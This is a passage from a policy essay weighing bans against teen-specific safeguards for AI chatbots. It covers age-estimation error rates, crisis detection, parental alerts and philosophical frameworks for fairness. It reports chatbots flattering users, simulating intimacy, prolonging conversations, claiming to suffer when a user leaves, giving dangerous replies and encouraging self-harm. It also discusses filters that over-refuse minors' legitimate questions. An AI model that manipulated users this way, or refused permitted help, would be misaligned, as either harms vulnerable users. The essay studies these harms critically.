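Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested this rule in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The August 2025 update has results for 33 algorithms on photos from immigration offices. The table shows how often three of these algorithms judged a minor to be 25 or older.

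| Group | Regula | Yoti (newest version) | Unissey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Age 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Boys aged 14 to 17 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Girls aged 14 to 17 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 12.7% |
| Boys aged 17 born in Eastern Europe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Girls aged 17 born in West Africa | 9% | 14% | 29% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the software, and the worst algorithm in the test passed more than half of 17-year-olds. Even Regula, one of the most accurate, passed about one in eleven of the 17-year-old girls born in West Africa, but none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. Girls passed more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms. If a teen policy relied on this software alone, girls would lose its safeguards more often than boys, even though they are more likely to ask chatbots for support.

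These figures may overstate how well the algorithms would work for a chatbot. The office photos were well lit and taken from the front, and the algorithms generally did worse on webcam photos from border crossings. They would probably do even worse on a selfie taken in a dark bedroom.

The buffer protects minors but burdens young adults. With Regula's software, Challenge-25 sends 12.6% of adults aged 18 to 71 to a second check, but about 96% of 18-year-olds. Lowering the threshold to 22 cuts the share of adults sent to a second check to 6.9%, but raises the share of 13-to-17-year-olds who pass from 0.3% to 2.1%. The figures for minors give more weight to older teenagers. An 18-year-old who is sent to a second check and has no documents may be stuck in the teen version, or shut out under a ban.

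NIST records region of birth but not skin tone, for which the main evidence is an Australian government trial. Accounts of that trial conflict. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) found that the best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, and that some were less accurate for non-Caucasian and female-presenting users near an age limit. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New report tests digital age checks in Australia*, the models often passed too many underage users with darker skin.

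Yet the trial's final report also found "no significant evidence" of systematic differences between skin tones. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis that disputes this. The newspaper found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or South-East Asian background, so it was more likely to pass minors from these groups and to reject people from them who were old enough. Given NIST's results, the Guardian's reading is more believable.

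Disability can instead lower the age estimate. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that both models it tested tended to place adults with Down syndrome in children's age ranges. In one set of results, the software classified 15 of 51 images of people in their twenties as ages 10 to 19.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that error rates and gaps between demographic groups were falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms in May 2026. However, no camera can reliably distinguish someone aged 17 years and 11 months from someone who turned 18 last week. The Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two or three years on either side of an age limit, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation*. For a limit of 18, that zone includes many of the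 older teenagers who use chatbots most for support.

The last method predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI announced such a system for ChatGPT in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the model considers the times of day someone uses ChatGPT, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can take a selfie to leave the teen version, but this brings back the errors of face estimation for anyone who looks young.

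According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction may also move someone from the adult version to the teen one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck in the teen version, though complaints can't show how common this is. Minors whom the model classifies as adults have little reason to complain, so that error would be harder to notice. The model may misjudge age when a family shares one account, or when a 15-year-old who can't sleep chats at three in the morning instead of after school.

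The Age Assurance Technology Trial found that services could infer age from other records, such as electoral enrolment, school year or transaction history, which helps people without documents. Ambrose proposes that parents switch on a "child flag" when they set up a phone or computer, and that apps be required to look for it. This would spare adults the checks, but a child whose parents never set the flag would look like an adult to every app. Those parents may also be the least likely to notice a harmful conversation.

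### Noticing danger in a conversation

A chatbot that is open to minors has to detect when one of them is in trouble. The chatbot, or a separate program that reads the conversation, determines from the teenager's words whether to carry on, suggest a crisis line or alert someone.

In the 2025 tests with simulated teenagers, general-purpose chatbots missed the need for professional help in 10% of cases and companion chatbots missed it in 60%. These figures are only a rough guide to how often detection fails, and newer models may do better, but a policy for teenagers that relied on detection would be hard to defend if it missed 60% of cases.

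Age errors add to these failures if a company gives crisis protection only to accounts it believes belong to minors. For example, an age check that recognises 93% of 17-year-olds, followed by a detector that recognises 90% of crises, would protect about 84% of 17-year-olds in crisis. Running the detector for everyone would remove the error from the age check.

Chatbots may respond less well to a crisis in a long conversation. In a test, a researcher writes a message that is plainly about a crisis, but a real teenager might mention skipping lunch on Monday, giving away a guitar on Thursday and feeling "done" on Sunday. Chat logs from people who reported severe harm after long use include dangerous replies, but they can't show how much worse chatbots get as a conversation grows.

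Parents and psychologists disagree about what a detector should look for. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected excerpts from the Character.AI chats of 11 users aged 13 to 21. They showed them to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as it mentioned suicide or flirting. The experts looked for a pattern, such as lasting dependence or repeated references to self-harm.

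A detector that reacts to single events catches a crisis early but will also flag song lyrics, history homework and horror stories. One that waits for a pattern raises fewer false alarms but may act too late for a teenager who mentions suicide only once. It also needs access to earlier conversations, which New York's limit on memory could block unless a separate safety program is allowed to read the history.

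Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 teenagers are in danger, and that the detector flags 18 of them along with 5% of the rest. It raises 67 alarms, of which 49 are false, and misses two teenagers who are in danger. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a crisis number to the reply, but it can do a lot if it ends the conversation or triggers a call to a parent. False alarms will most often affect teenagers who write about dark subjects without being in danger.

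The two teenagers whom the detector misses may both write in a dialect or slang that it doesn't recognise. If so, it misses every teenager in danger who writes that way and still has a 90% success rate. A detector that treats words such as "gay" or "trans" as signs of sexual content or distress would also produce more false alarms for LGBTQ teenagers. The overall rates from the 2025 tests can't show whether either happens. Researchers could find out by testing messages that describe the same crisis in different dialects and with different words for identity.

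The reports that governments now ask for won't show these errors either. Ambrose notes that California requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. In the example, the company would report 67 referrals, but not that 49 of them were false alarms or that it missed two teenagers. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting, so outsiders have little other evidence.

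### Asking and alerting parents

Parental consent rules let a parent decide whether a teenager gets access. Alerts and summaries show the parent what happens afterwards. Both work best for teenagers with attentive and kind parents, and many of those teenagers already have someone to talk to.

Still, there is a good case for involving parents. A parent knows whether a child is grieving or has been ill, information a chatbot may lack, and can take the child to a doctor. Few young people who ask chatbots for advice tell a trusted adult, so some parents will learn of a crisis only if the chatbot alerts them. Ambrose argues that parental controls suit different families better than a uniform ban, because a feature that is addictive for one child may be valuable to another. Ambrose calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents, who could set time limits, adjust privacy settings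 and turn off rewards and push notifications.

EFF uses the same idea against the bill. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to a single federal mandate for how teenagers get access to AI. A family that trusts a 17-year-old to use ChatGPT without supervision would have to follow the same procedure as one that doesn't. Ambrose and EFF both want families to be able to make different choices, but they disagree over whether a law that requires controls allows that. Optional controls would meet EFF's objection better, but they would do nothing for children whose parents ignore the controls.

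Parental consent rules and conversation summaries fail minors most when the parent is the problem. A closeted 15-year-old may want to ask a chatbot whether being attracted to boys makes him gay. Under a consent rule, he first has to explain to his parents why he wants a chatbot. If they agree, a summary of his conversations later sent to them may out him. If he expects this, he won't ask, and the summary will show nothing wrong. This situation is not rare, since only about half of the LGBTQ+ young people in The Trevor Project's 2025 survey had a supportive home.

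The parents Yu and colleagues interviewed worried about chatbots promoting values that conflict with family beliefs, including beliefs about sexual identity. They wanted notifications about sensitive topics such as sex, drugs and bullying, with summaries and advice on how to follow up. A company that designed its alerts around these wishes could end up revealing a teenager's sexuality to the parents the teenager most needs to hide it from.

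An alert can endanger a teenager who is abused at home. A girl who writes that her stepfather hits her has raised a subject that a safety program should flag. If the alert goes to the family account, he may read it before anyone can help her. The experts in the study preferred alerts only in a crisis and wanted stronger links to professionals. Limiting alerts to crises would avoid most needless disclosures, but a crisis alert that goes only to parents would still fail her.

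Ambrose suggests requiring companions that act like teachers, therapists or nurses to report abuse as those professionals do. This would bypass the abuser, but it could also discourage teenagers from confiding, since some LGBTQ+ young people already avoid mental health care for fear that someone will call the police or put them in hospital. A teenager could instead name an aunt, a teacher or a counsellor to receive alerts. The most isolated teenagers may have nobody to name, and for them a crisis line is probably the best contact.

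Monitoring can also damage relationships in families that were getting along. Yu and colleagues cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps were one-star, and many children complained that the apps had hurt their relationship with their parents. Contented children are less likely to write reviews, so the share of all children who are unhappy with the apps is surely lower. Still, a teenager who feels watched may move to a chatbot with no controls, as some do under a ban.

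Relying on parental involvement also leaves some teenagers under-protected. A parent who agrees to everything and never opens a summary gives legal permission but no supervision. Parental controls can also fail when parents are careful. The Texas mother who testified about her autistic son had used them, and he still came to serious harm.

### Limiting topics and style

A topic limit decides what a chatbot may discuss with a minor. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's teen version blocks content that includes graphic violence, sexual role-play, depictions of self-harm and extreme beauty standards. Few parents would want a 13-year-old to see any of this. Topic limits cause trouble when a minor asks a question that resembles the blocked content, such as how to stop cutting themselves or whether a sexual experience counts as assault.

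Ambrose warns that a vague legal duty to prevent harm to minors would make companies overcorrect and block helpful material on mental health, suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. This is a forecast by someone who opposes such duties. But the incentive is plausible, because a company risks a lawsuit if it answers badly and almost nothing if it refuses. Teenagers who can't ask the same questions at home would lose the most.

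Filters can be too strict and too lenient at once, as Character.AI's young users complained. Topic limits also don't help a teenager who talks only about homework and football but can't bear to log off.

The people Yu and colleagues interviewed judged conversations mostly by context rather than topic. They considered the teenager's age and maturity, any history of trauma, the AI character's age, who was leading the conversation and how often such conversations happened. They saw some benefit in age-appropriate chats, which could let teenagers rehearse a real relationship or learn about boundaries. By this standard, a 16-year-old who practises asking someone out is in a different position from a 13-year-old whom an adult character is steering towards romance, though a filter might block both conversations or neither.

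They also wanted chatbots to use soft stops instead of abrupt refusals, such as slowing the conversation down, asking the teenager to reflect or explaining why a situation is risky. Other suggestions included film-style ratings and cards that disclose a character's age, values and likely behaviour. These ideas would probably leave fewer teenagers feeling rejected in the middle of a difficult conversation. But the study interviewed only adults, and there is no evidence yet that any of their proposals would reduce harm.

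Style limits change how a chatbot talks. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) recommends how to design chatbots for ages 13 to 18, based on consultations with experts, companies and young people. It focuses on behaviour more than on topics or product types, because a general-purpose chatbot can become a companion in private. Its main concerns are chatbots that simulate intimacy, validate everything or keep a teenager talking without a purpose. Disagreement and embarrassment help adolescents learn to deal with people, and a chatbot that always agrees removes both.

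The same paper acknowledges that supportive tools could most help teenagers who are socially anxious, isolated or without a trusted adult. These teenagers may also feel the loss of a warm style more than others, since anxious children and those with poorer family relationships were more likely to prefer it in the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang. A less warm chatbot could protect them from becoming reliant on it but also drive some of them away. The best compromise is probably a chatbot that is kind but doesn't claim to love or miss the user.

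### Design rules for users of every age

A government could apply some of these limits to everyone. JCOTS recommends that laws reduce extreme harms for all users and target design features instead of content. It identifies four groups of risky features: excessive agreement, design that makes a chatbot seem human, tactics that prolong conversations, and weak ways of ending them. Chatbots with these features have harmed adults too.

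Universal rules don't need to sort users by age. If face estimation mistook a 17-year-old girl for 25, she would still get a chatbot that doesn't beg her to stay. A closeted teenager wouldn't need a parent's permission, and nobody would lose protection at 18. The rules would also remove one reason to lie about age, because the adult version would no longer be the only warm or flattering one.

Many adults want sexual role-play or violent fiction, and a government that allows these for adults but not minors needs an age check even without a chatbot ban. Rules that apply to all ages would also take features from adults who enjoy them safely. JCOTS would reduce this loss by setting protective defaults and letting users change some of them, but a determined 14-year-old could change them too.

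Ambrose says policymakers should not "scapegoat sycophancy" and would let parents restrict flattery for their own children. Leaving the choice to parents seems too weak for the most manipulative features. Some flattery may be harmless, but it is hard to think of a teenager who benefits when a chatbot claims to suffer because the user wants to leave.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) goes further and proposes that companies prove companion chatbots safe before selling them, as drug makers must. Many are already on sale, so Bernstein would treat the bills people call bans as recalls, which remove a product until its maker fixes it. Today, a company that makes its chatbot less addictive loses users to rivals, but a recall would hold every company to the same standard.

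During a recall, the same teenagers lose access as under a ban, but they can later get a safer product back. How much this helps them depends on how long the redesign takes and on whether regulators test the new version with isolated and distressed teenagers or only with average users. A chatbot could pass a test with average users and still fail the small group that relies on it most.

### Who bears each error

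In the table, "no figure" means that none of the evidence above measures how often the error happens. Each figure covers only the group or test named in its cell.

| Mechanism | Who bears over-restriction | Who bears under-protection |
|---|---|---|
| Typed birthdate | Minors who answer honestly (no figure) | Minors who lie (no figure for chatbots) |
| Documents | Adults without accepted or matching documents (no figure) | Minors who borrow an adult's document (no figure) |
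| Face estimates | Young adults: about 96% of 18-year-olds need a second check with Regula's software at a threshold of 25 (Hanaoka and colleagues); adults with Down syndrome | Older minors and girls, especially those born in West Africa: 9% of these girls pass at 17 with the same software (Hanaoka and colleagues) |
| Prediction from behaviour | Adults whose habits resemble a minor's (no figure) | Minors whose habits resemble an adult's (no figure) |
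| Danger detection | Teenagers who write about dark subjects but are safe (no figure) | Teenagers in crisis: general-purpose chatbots missed 10% of simulated cases and companions 60% (no figure by dialect or identity) |
| Parental consent | Teenagers whose parents refuse or whom they dare not ask (no figure) | Teenagers whose parents agree but don't supervise (no figure) |
| Parental alerts | Closeted or abused teenagers who stop confiding (no figure) | Teenagers whose parents ignore the alert or are the danger (no figure) |
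| Topic limits | Teenagers with questions about sexuality, self-harm or eating (no figure) | Teenagers who become dependent through permitted topics (no figure) |
| Style limits for minors | Anxious teenagers who find a warm style easier to confide in (no figure) | Minors whom the age check takes for adults (depends on the check) |
| Design rules for everyone | Users of any age who benefit from the restricted features (no figure) | Minors who see material that is allowed for adults (no figure) |

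## How should uneven errors count when policies are compared?

A ban and a context-sensitive policy both fail some teenagers, often different ones. To choose between them, a government needs estimates of what each group gains and loses. It also needs a view on whose losses matter most, because people who agree on the estimates can still disagree about the policy.

### A formula for comparing policies

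For each group of teenagers, let B be the total gain from chatbots under open access and H the total harm. A policy blocks a share f of the gains and prevents a share d of the harms. The group therefore keeps (1 − f) × B in gains and still suffers (1 − d) × H in harm. Multiply the difference by a weight w, which reflects how much the group counts, and add up the groups:

Score = sum over groups of w × [(1 − f) × B − (1 − d) × H]

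Over-restriction raises f, and under-protection lowers d. A group's *error burden* is its total loss from both errors, f × B + (1 − d) × H, and its unweighted score is B minus that burden.

A ban that everyone obeyed would have f = d = 1 and would score zero for every group, whatever the weights. Zero stands for life without the chatbot, and B and H are measured against that baseline, so a ban can score zero and still change users' lives. The formula leaves out the distress of users who are already attached when a ban begins. Including it would put a new ban below zero at first.

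In the invented population of 1,000 users, 100 isolated teenagers gain 600 points and suffer 800 points of harm, while the 900 others gain 450 and suffer 360. A context-sensitive policy that blocked 15% of the gains and prevented 70% of the harms in both groups would leave the isolated users with 510 points of gain and 240 of harm, for a score of +270. The others would score +274.5.

Now suppose the policy works less well for isolated users, perhaps because their harm comes from a slowly growing reliance that no filter catches. It blocks 30% of their gains and prevents only 40% of their harms. They keep 420 points of gains, suffer 480 points of harm, and end up at −60.

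| Policy | 100 isolated users | 900 other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | −200 | +90 | −110 |
| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teen policy that works equally well for both groups | +270 | +274.5 | +544.5 |
| Teen policy that works worse for isolated users | −60 | +274.5 | +214.5 |
| Ban that 40% of isolated users evade | −80 | 0 | −80 |

If the teen policy works equally well for both groups, it is better than the ban for both. The comparison is harder if the policy works worse for isolated users. Nobody has measured f or d for a real policy.

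### Adding up, or giving priority to the worse off

Utilitarians would give every group a weight of 1 and choose the policy with the largest total, regardless of who gains or loses. By that rule, the uneven policy is better than a ban, with a score of +214.5 against zero. Compared with a ban, it leaves 100 isolated teenagers worse off by a total of 60 points and 900 others better off by a total of 274.5.

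Many people think it should matter who gains and who loses. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a case from Thomas Nagel about a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thinks there is a strong reason to choose the city, because the disabled child's smaller benefit is more urgent.

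Parfit calls one explanation of this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." It doesn't depend on comparing people with each other. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, comforting a lonely 15-year-old matters more because her life is going badly, and it would matter just as much if all her classmates were lonely too.

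The Priority View doesn't specify how much more a worse-off person should count, and Parfit admits that people must use their judgement. For Nagel's family, the disabled child's wellbeing would have to count more than five times as much to justify moving to the city. In the chatbot example, the ban becomes better than the uneven policy once a point for an isolated user counts more than about 4.6 times as much as a point for anyone else (274.5 divided by 60). Someone who counts it double or triple should still choose the uneven policy. Five times is a lot, though not absurd if isolated teenagers are doing very badly.

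A government could also make the priority absolute and choose whatever is best for the worst-off group, however much everyone else loses. John Rawls made a principle of this kind famous, though he meant it for a society's basic institutions and not for single laws. If isolated teenagers are the worst-off group, this rule favors the ban, which leaves them at zero, over the alternative, which leaves them at −60. The usual complaint about the rule is that it ignores gains to everyone else, however large. Here, it would still favor the ban if the other 900 stood to gain a thousand times as much.

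A small improvement in the policy would also reverse the verdict. If the policy prevented 47.5% of the harm to isolated users instead of 40%, they would do as well under it as under the ban, and above 47.5% they would do better.

Evasion can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose 40% of isolated users get round the ban and use services with no protection for minors. Isolated users as a group would then have 40% of the gains and harms of open access, and their score would be −80. The uneven policy, at −60, would be better for the worst-off group. It would also be better on the weighted sum, whatever weight isolated users are given. The ranking changes when 30% of isolated users evade the ban. For comparison, about seven in ten Australian children with social media accounts kept them in the first months of the country's social media ban.

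But teenagers can evade a teen policy too. If one in seven isolated users posed as an adult and lost all protection, the policy would also score −80 for the group. An argument against a ban based on evasion therefore has to show that teenagers would evade the ban substantially more than the alternative.

### Who counts as worst off?

Even for someone who cares most about isolated teenagers, asking which policy is best for them as a group is not enough, because the worst-off people in the example are a small part of that group. Under the uneven policy, 12 of the 100 isolated users still come to serious harm and lose 40 points each, as do about three of the others. Giving priority to the worse off therefore adds weight to the harms as well as to the comfort.

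Even a little of that extra weight can change the result. Across both groups, the uneven policy preserves 802.5 points of gains and leaves 588 points of harm. If a point of harm counts 1.4 times as much as a point of gain, the ban scores higher. If gains to isolated users also count double, harm has to count about 2.1 times as much for the ban to score higher. Both sides of the debate can appeal to the most vulnerable teenagers, though they usually mean different groups of teenagers.

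A rule that put the worst-off *individual* first would go further, ranking the ban above any policy that left even one teenager seriously harmed, unless the ban left somebody equally badly off. That could happen if, for instance, a chatbot would have persuaded a suicidal teenager to call a helpline. It can't happen in the worked example, where nobody gains more than 10 points.

Parfit also distinguishes between people whose lives are going worse as a whole, people who are worse off at the moment, and people with the most urgent needs. A popular 17-year-old who is suicidal for one night has a more urgent need than a lonely 13-year-old who wants to chat about cartoons, even if the 13-year-old's life is worse as a whole. Giving extra weight to groups such as isolated or LGBTQ teenagers favours people whose lives are going worse as a whole, while a crisis detector favours people with urgent needs.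 Parfit sets urgent need aside because it isn't an egalitarian concern, but for a chatbot used in emergencies it seems at least as sensible a priority.

The ethics of a ban also depend on whether chatbots help and harm the same teenagers. If they help some and harm others, a ban takes comfort from the first group to protect the second. When the same teenagers are both helped and harmed, a ban is more like a seat-belt law, which restricts people for their own good. The objection to it is then mainly about freedom, and much less about sacrificing one teenager for another.

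### Equal error rates

Computer scientists have developed another idea of fairness for systems that sort people, which is that the system should make mistakes equally often in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call one version "equalized odds". For chatbots, it would mean that the same share of helpful conversations gets through for isolated users as for everyone else, and the same share of harmful ones. In the formula, f and d must each be the same for both groups, provided that the conversations within each category matter equally.

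The teen policy that works equally well for both groups passes this test, and the uneven one fails. A ban that everyone obeys also passes, because it blocks everything for everyone, and open access passes because it blocks nothing for anyone. Hardt and colleagues point out that any rule that makes the same decision about everybody trivially passes the test, so they look for the most accurate system that passes. A politician who defends a ban can correctly say that it treats all groups alike, but the same is true of having no rules at all, and it stops being true of the ban once one group evades it more than another.

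A practical attraction of requiring equal error rates is that a company whose detector missed isolated teenagers couldn't make up for it by doing well with the rest. Hardt and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of poor predictions onto the decision maker, who can respond by improving them.

Checking this is difficult because their method needs data on actual outcomes. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, but nobody can find out whether a blocked conversation would have helped a teenager get through the night.

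Equal error rates can also conflict with other kinds of fairness. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the users who are in danger and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, in both groups. Among the 100 isolated users, 20 are in danger, so it flags 18 users correctly and 4 wrongly. Among the 900 others, 9 are in danger, so it flags about 8 correctly and 45 wrongly. A flag is therefore correct 82% of the time for isolated users but 15% of the time for the others.

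A counsellor who follows up on flags would have good reason to call the isolated teenagers first. If the company instead adjusted the detector so that a flag was equally likely to be correct in both groups, its error rates would no longer be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no clever design can remove this conflict. They considered three conditions for a system that gives each person a risk score:

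- A given score means the same probability of danger in every group.
- People who are in danger get the same average score in every group.
- People who are not in danger get the same average score in every group.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups face the same overall risk. Isolated teenagers probably face a higher risk than others, so critics can accuse any realistic detector of some kind of bias. This doesn't justify a ban, which treats a 20% risk and a 1% risk alike. But a government has to decide which kind of unfairness it minds most before it can judge whether a teen policy is fair enough.

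### Levelling down

If a regulator ordered the company behind the uneven policy to equalise its error rates, the company could comply by improving its service for isolated users. It could also comply by making the service worse for everybody else, until it blocked 30% of their gains and prevented only 40% of their harms. That would leave nobody better off. The others' total would fall from +274.5 to +99, isolated users would stay at −60, and the overall total would drop to +39.

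In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many standard fairness methods achieve equality by "levelling down", or making results worse for the better-off group. In cancer screening, for instance, this can mean missing more cancers in the group that the test used to serve best.

Parfit raises the same problem for anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself. Such a person has to accept that it would be in one way better if sighted people went blind, even if that did nothing for the blind. Many people find this absurd. Egalitarians have several replies:

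- Equality is only one value among others, so blinding people would still be wrong overall. Parfit answers that this misses the point, since the objection is to the idea that there would be *anything* good about it.
- People who are worse off may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. This avoids the objection, at the price of no longer treating inequality as bad wherever it occurs.
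- Inequality might be bad for the people at the bottom even if they don't know about it. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit rejects this, since it is not bad for me when strangers I have never heard of become better off.
- Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection is less devastating than it looks. It seems to assume that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. That is open to doubt, since many people think it bad when a cruel person flourishes, even if nobody suffers as a result.

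A ban is levelling down only in some circumstances. If the alternative is a teen policy that works equally well for both groups, a ban takes each from about +270 to zero and helps neither. If the alternative is the uneven policy, a ban raises isolated users from −60 to zero, which benefits them. A ban that works will also nearly always help some individuals who would otherwise have come to harm. The levelling-down objection is therefore a good reply to someone who wants a ban because unequal access is unfair, but not to someone who wants one because chatbots hurt children.

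Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with minimum ones. A regulator might require a chatbot to prevent at least 60% of the harm in every group and block at most 30% of the gains. If the uneven policy met that standard for isolated users, their score would rise from −60 to +100, and the company would gain nothing by serving the others worse. This looks like the best of the rules for regulating a chatbot that stays open to minors, but a company that can't reach the minimum for isolated teenagers may exclude minors entirely.

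### Harm that cannot be undone

The strongest argument for a ban is that some harm is permanent, while a teenager who loses a chatbot can find other comfort or wait until 18. McQue describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Even if nobody can establish how much the chatbots contributed to her death, a small chance that they did weighs heavily against a lot of ordinary comfort.

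The example can be used to calculate how heavily a death must count for a ban to be the better policy. With 100,000 users, the teen policy that works equally well for both groups would score 54,450 points. Suppose that open access would cause one death among those users, and that the teen policy prevents 70% of such deaths. The ban is then better only if a death counts for more than 181,500 points, which equals 18,150 isolated teenagers each gaining 10 points. Some people will think a death is worse than that. Others reject the calculation because they don't believe any amount of comfort can outweigh a death.

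Open access may also save lives. If it would save one of the 100,000, and the policy preserved 85% of that benefit, the policy would save 0.85 lives for every 0.3 lost, and the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. A few Replika users have said that the chatbot stopped their suicidal thoughts, but nobody has a credible estimate of how often chatbots cause or prevent deaths. The irreversibility of death is a reason to give it great weight, but it favours a ban only if chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent under the best available alternative.

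Lost comfort isn't always recoverable either. Someone barred at 15 gets access at 18, but doesn't get to be 15 again.

Harmful conversations that a policy allows are also easier to see than helpful ones it blocks. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state's new law will create a public website for complaints about chatbot companies. Parents can report a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, but refusing a conversation that might have helped a teenager is not a violation. Ambrose, the ITIF analyst, complained in Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* that the Federal Trade Commission asked only about negative effects when it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025. Regulators who collect evidence this way will estimate H well but B poorly.

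Supporters of early action often appeal to precaution. MLex's *AI, social media firms should prioritize child safety in product design* (2026) summarises a UN brief that warns against a "wait-and-see" approach to AI but also urges companies not to rely on age limits alone. The children's rights group 5Rights' *Children are not test subjects* objects to untested AI systems reaching children, and 13 UN agencies and international organisations endorsed its joint statement that such systems must respect children's rights by default. This kind of precaution supports testing before launch at least as much as it supports a ban.

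### The duty not to harm and the duty to help

A company that offers a chatbot has a duty not to injure its users. Whether it has any duty to comfort lonely teenagers is much less clear, and few people would blame a company for not building a companion chatbot. Philosophers distinguish negative duties, such as not harming people, from positive duties to help them. Parfit notes that many people think it wrong to kill one person as a means of saving several others.

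A company that takes this seriously should give the harm it causes more weight than the comfort it fails to provide. A weight of 1.4 was enough to make closing the chatbot better than running the uneven policy, and a duty not to harm could easily justify a higher one. So Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was defensible even if many of them had been benefiting from it.

The argument has limits, though, because Parfit's case involves using someone's death as a means, whereas a chatbot company doesn't need anyone to be harmed to help the rest. And a company that has encouraged a 14-year-old to depend on a character for a year has helped create that user's need for it, so cutting the user off at short notice is closer to causing harm than to declining to help.

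When a government bans a chatbot, it actively takes something away, whereas when it allows one, any harm is done by a company. If acts are worse than omissions, a government should be slower to ban a chatbot than a company is to withdraw one. But protecting children is part of a government's job, so it can't excuse itself by saying that someone else did the damage. Because it has to answer for both errors, the distinction between acts and omissions gives it less guidance than it gives a company.

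### Children's rights

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) is the fullest official account of children's rights online. It interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but never ratified, so the comment doesn't bind American legislators. It also predates ChatGPT, though it covers artificial intelligence. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries, one of whom said that when you are sad, the internet can help you see something that brings you joy.

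Several of its principles support strict rules. States must protect children from risks to their lives, including incitement to suicide, and from businesses that infringe their rights, and may need to take precautionary measures. The Committee also holds that digital devices should not replace in-person contact among children or between children and their parents, which is close to the main worry about companion chatbots.

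Other principles count against a blanket ban. States should ensure that all children have equal and effective access to the digital environment, and the Committee says exclusion from digital services can be discrimination. It lists disabled children and lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender children among those who need protection from discrimination. Any restriction on children's freedom of expression, which includes seeking information, must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Rules should also reflect children's growing capacities, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike.

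A ban on all minors can burden some children far more than others, even though the same rule applies to all of them. This is a better objection than discrimination, which supporters can deny because the ban doesn't single out any group of children. In May 2026, free-expression officials from the UN, Europe, the Americas and Africa said in the *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression*, published by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, that blanket social media bans may disproportionately affect children without offline alternatives. UNICEF UK's *Age restrictions alone won't keep children safe online* similarly describes social media as a lifeline for isolated and marginalised children.

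Both statements are about social media, which connects children to each other, so they carry less weight for chatbots. The officials who signed the declaration saw a separate danger in chatbots. They warned that relying too much on chatbots for advice and companionship may distort how people see relationships and reality, and that the risk is greater for children.

The scope of a chatbot ban affects how far it interferes with rights. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether a sexual experience was assault is seeking information, which a ban on all chatbots would prevent. Romantic role-play with an invented character has a weaker claim to protection, so a ban on only companion chatbots is easier to justify.

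Whether a ban is *necessary* depends largely on whether a milder measure would protect children about as well, which the formula helps to estimate. If 40% of isolated users would evade a ban, it would prevent only 60% of the harm to them. A teen policy that would prevent 70% would then protect them better with less restriction. If the policy would prevent only 40%, a government could reasonably call the ban necessary.

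The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that social media bans are easy to circumvent and may push children into riskier spaces, and that limiting access to unsafe platforms "cannot stand as the endpoint" (UN News, 2026). His office's ten recommendations include confining age restrictions to specific harms, according to JURIST's *UN rights chief calls for effective regulation of online platform* (2026). For chatbots, that would suggest an age limit for sexual role-play, for example, but not for every conversation. A ban can still be compatible with human rights, but the government that wants one must show that it is justified.

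### Clinicians and their critics

The psychiatrist Allen Frances, writing with a psychologist and an education researcher, makes the clinical case for a ban in Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025). They present an open letter urging governments to ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18. The letter had about 1,200 signatures by that December. Its central claim is that children learn empathy and self-control through attachment to people, and that companion chatbots replace those attachments with something that always agrees. They argue that teenagers who retreat into simulated relationships miss the friction that would teach them to compromise and stand up for themselves.

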